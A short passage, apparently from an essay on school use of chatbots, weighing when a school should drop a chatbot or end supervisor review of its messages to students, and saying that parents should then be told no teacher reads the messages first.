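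If supervisors still miss serious errors after getting better information and more practice, and no automatic safeguard can catch those errors, the school should stop using the chatbot for that task. If the figures stay poor because supervisors mostly overrule good messages, and the chatbot rarely makes mistakes and those mistakes do little harm, the school should end the review, as with the moderator who added more errors than she removed. It should then tell parents, who may otherwise assume that a teacher still reads the messages before their children do.
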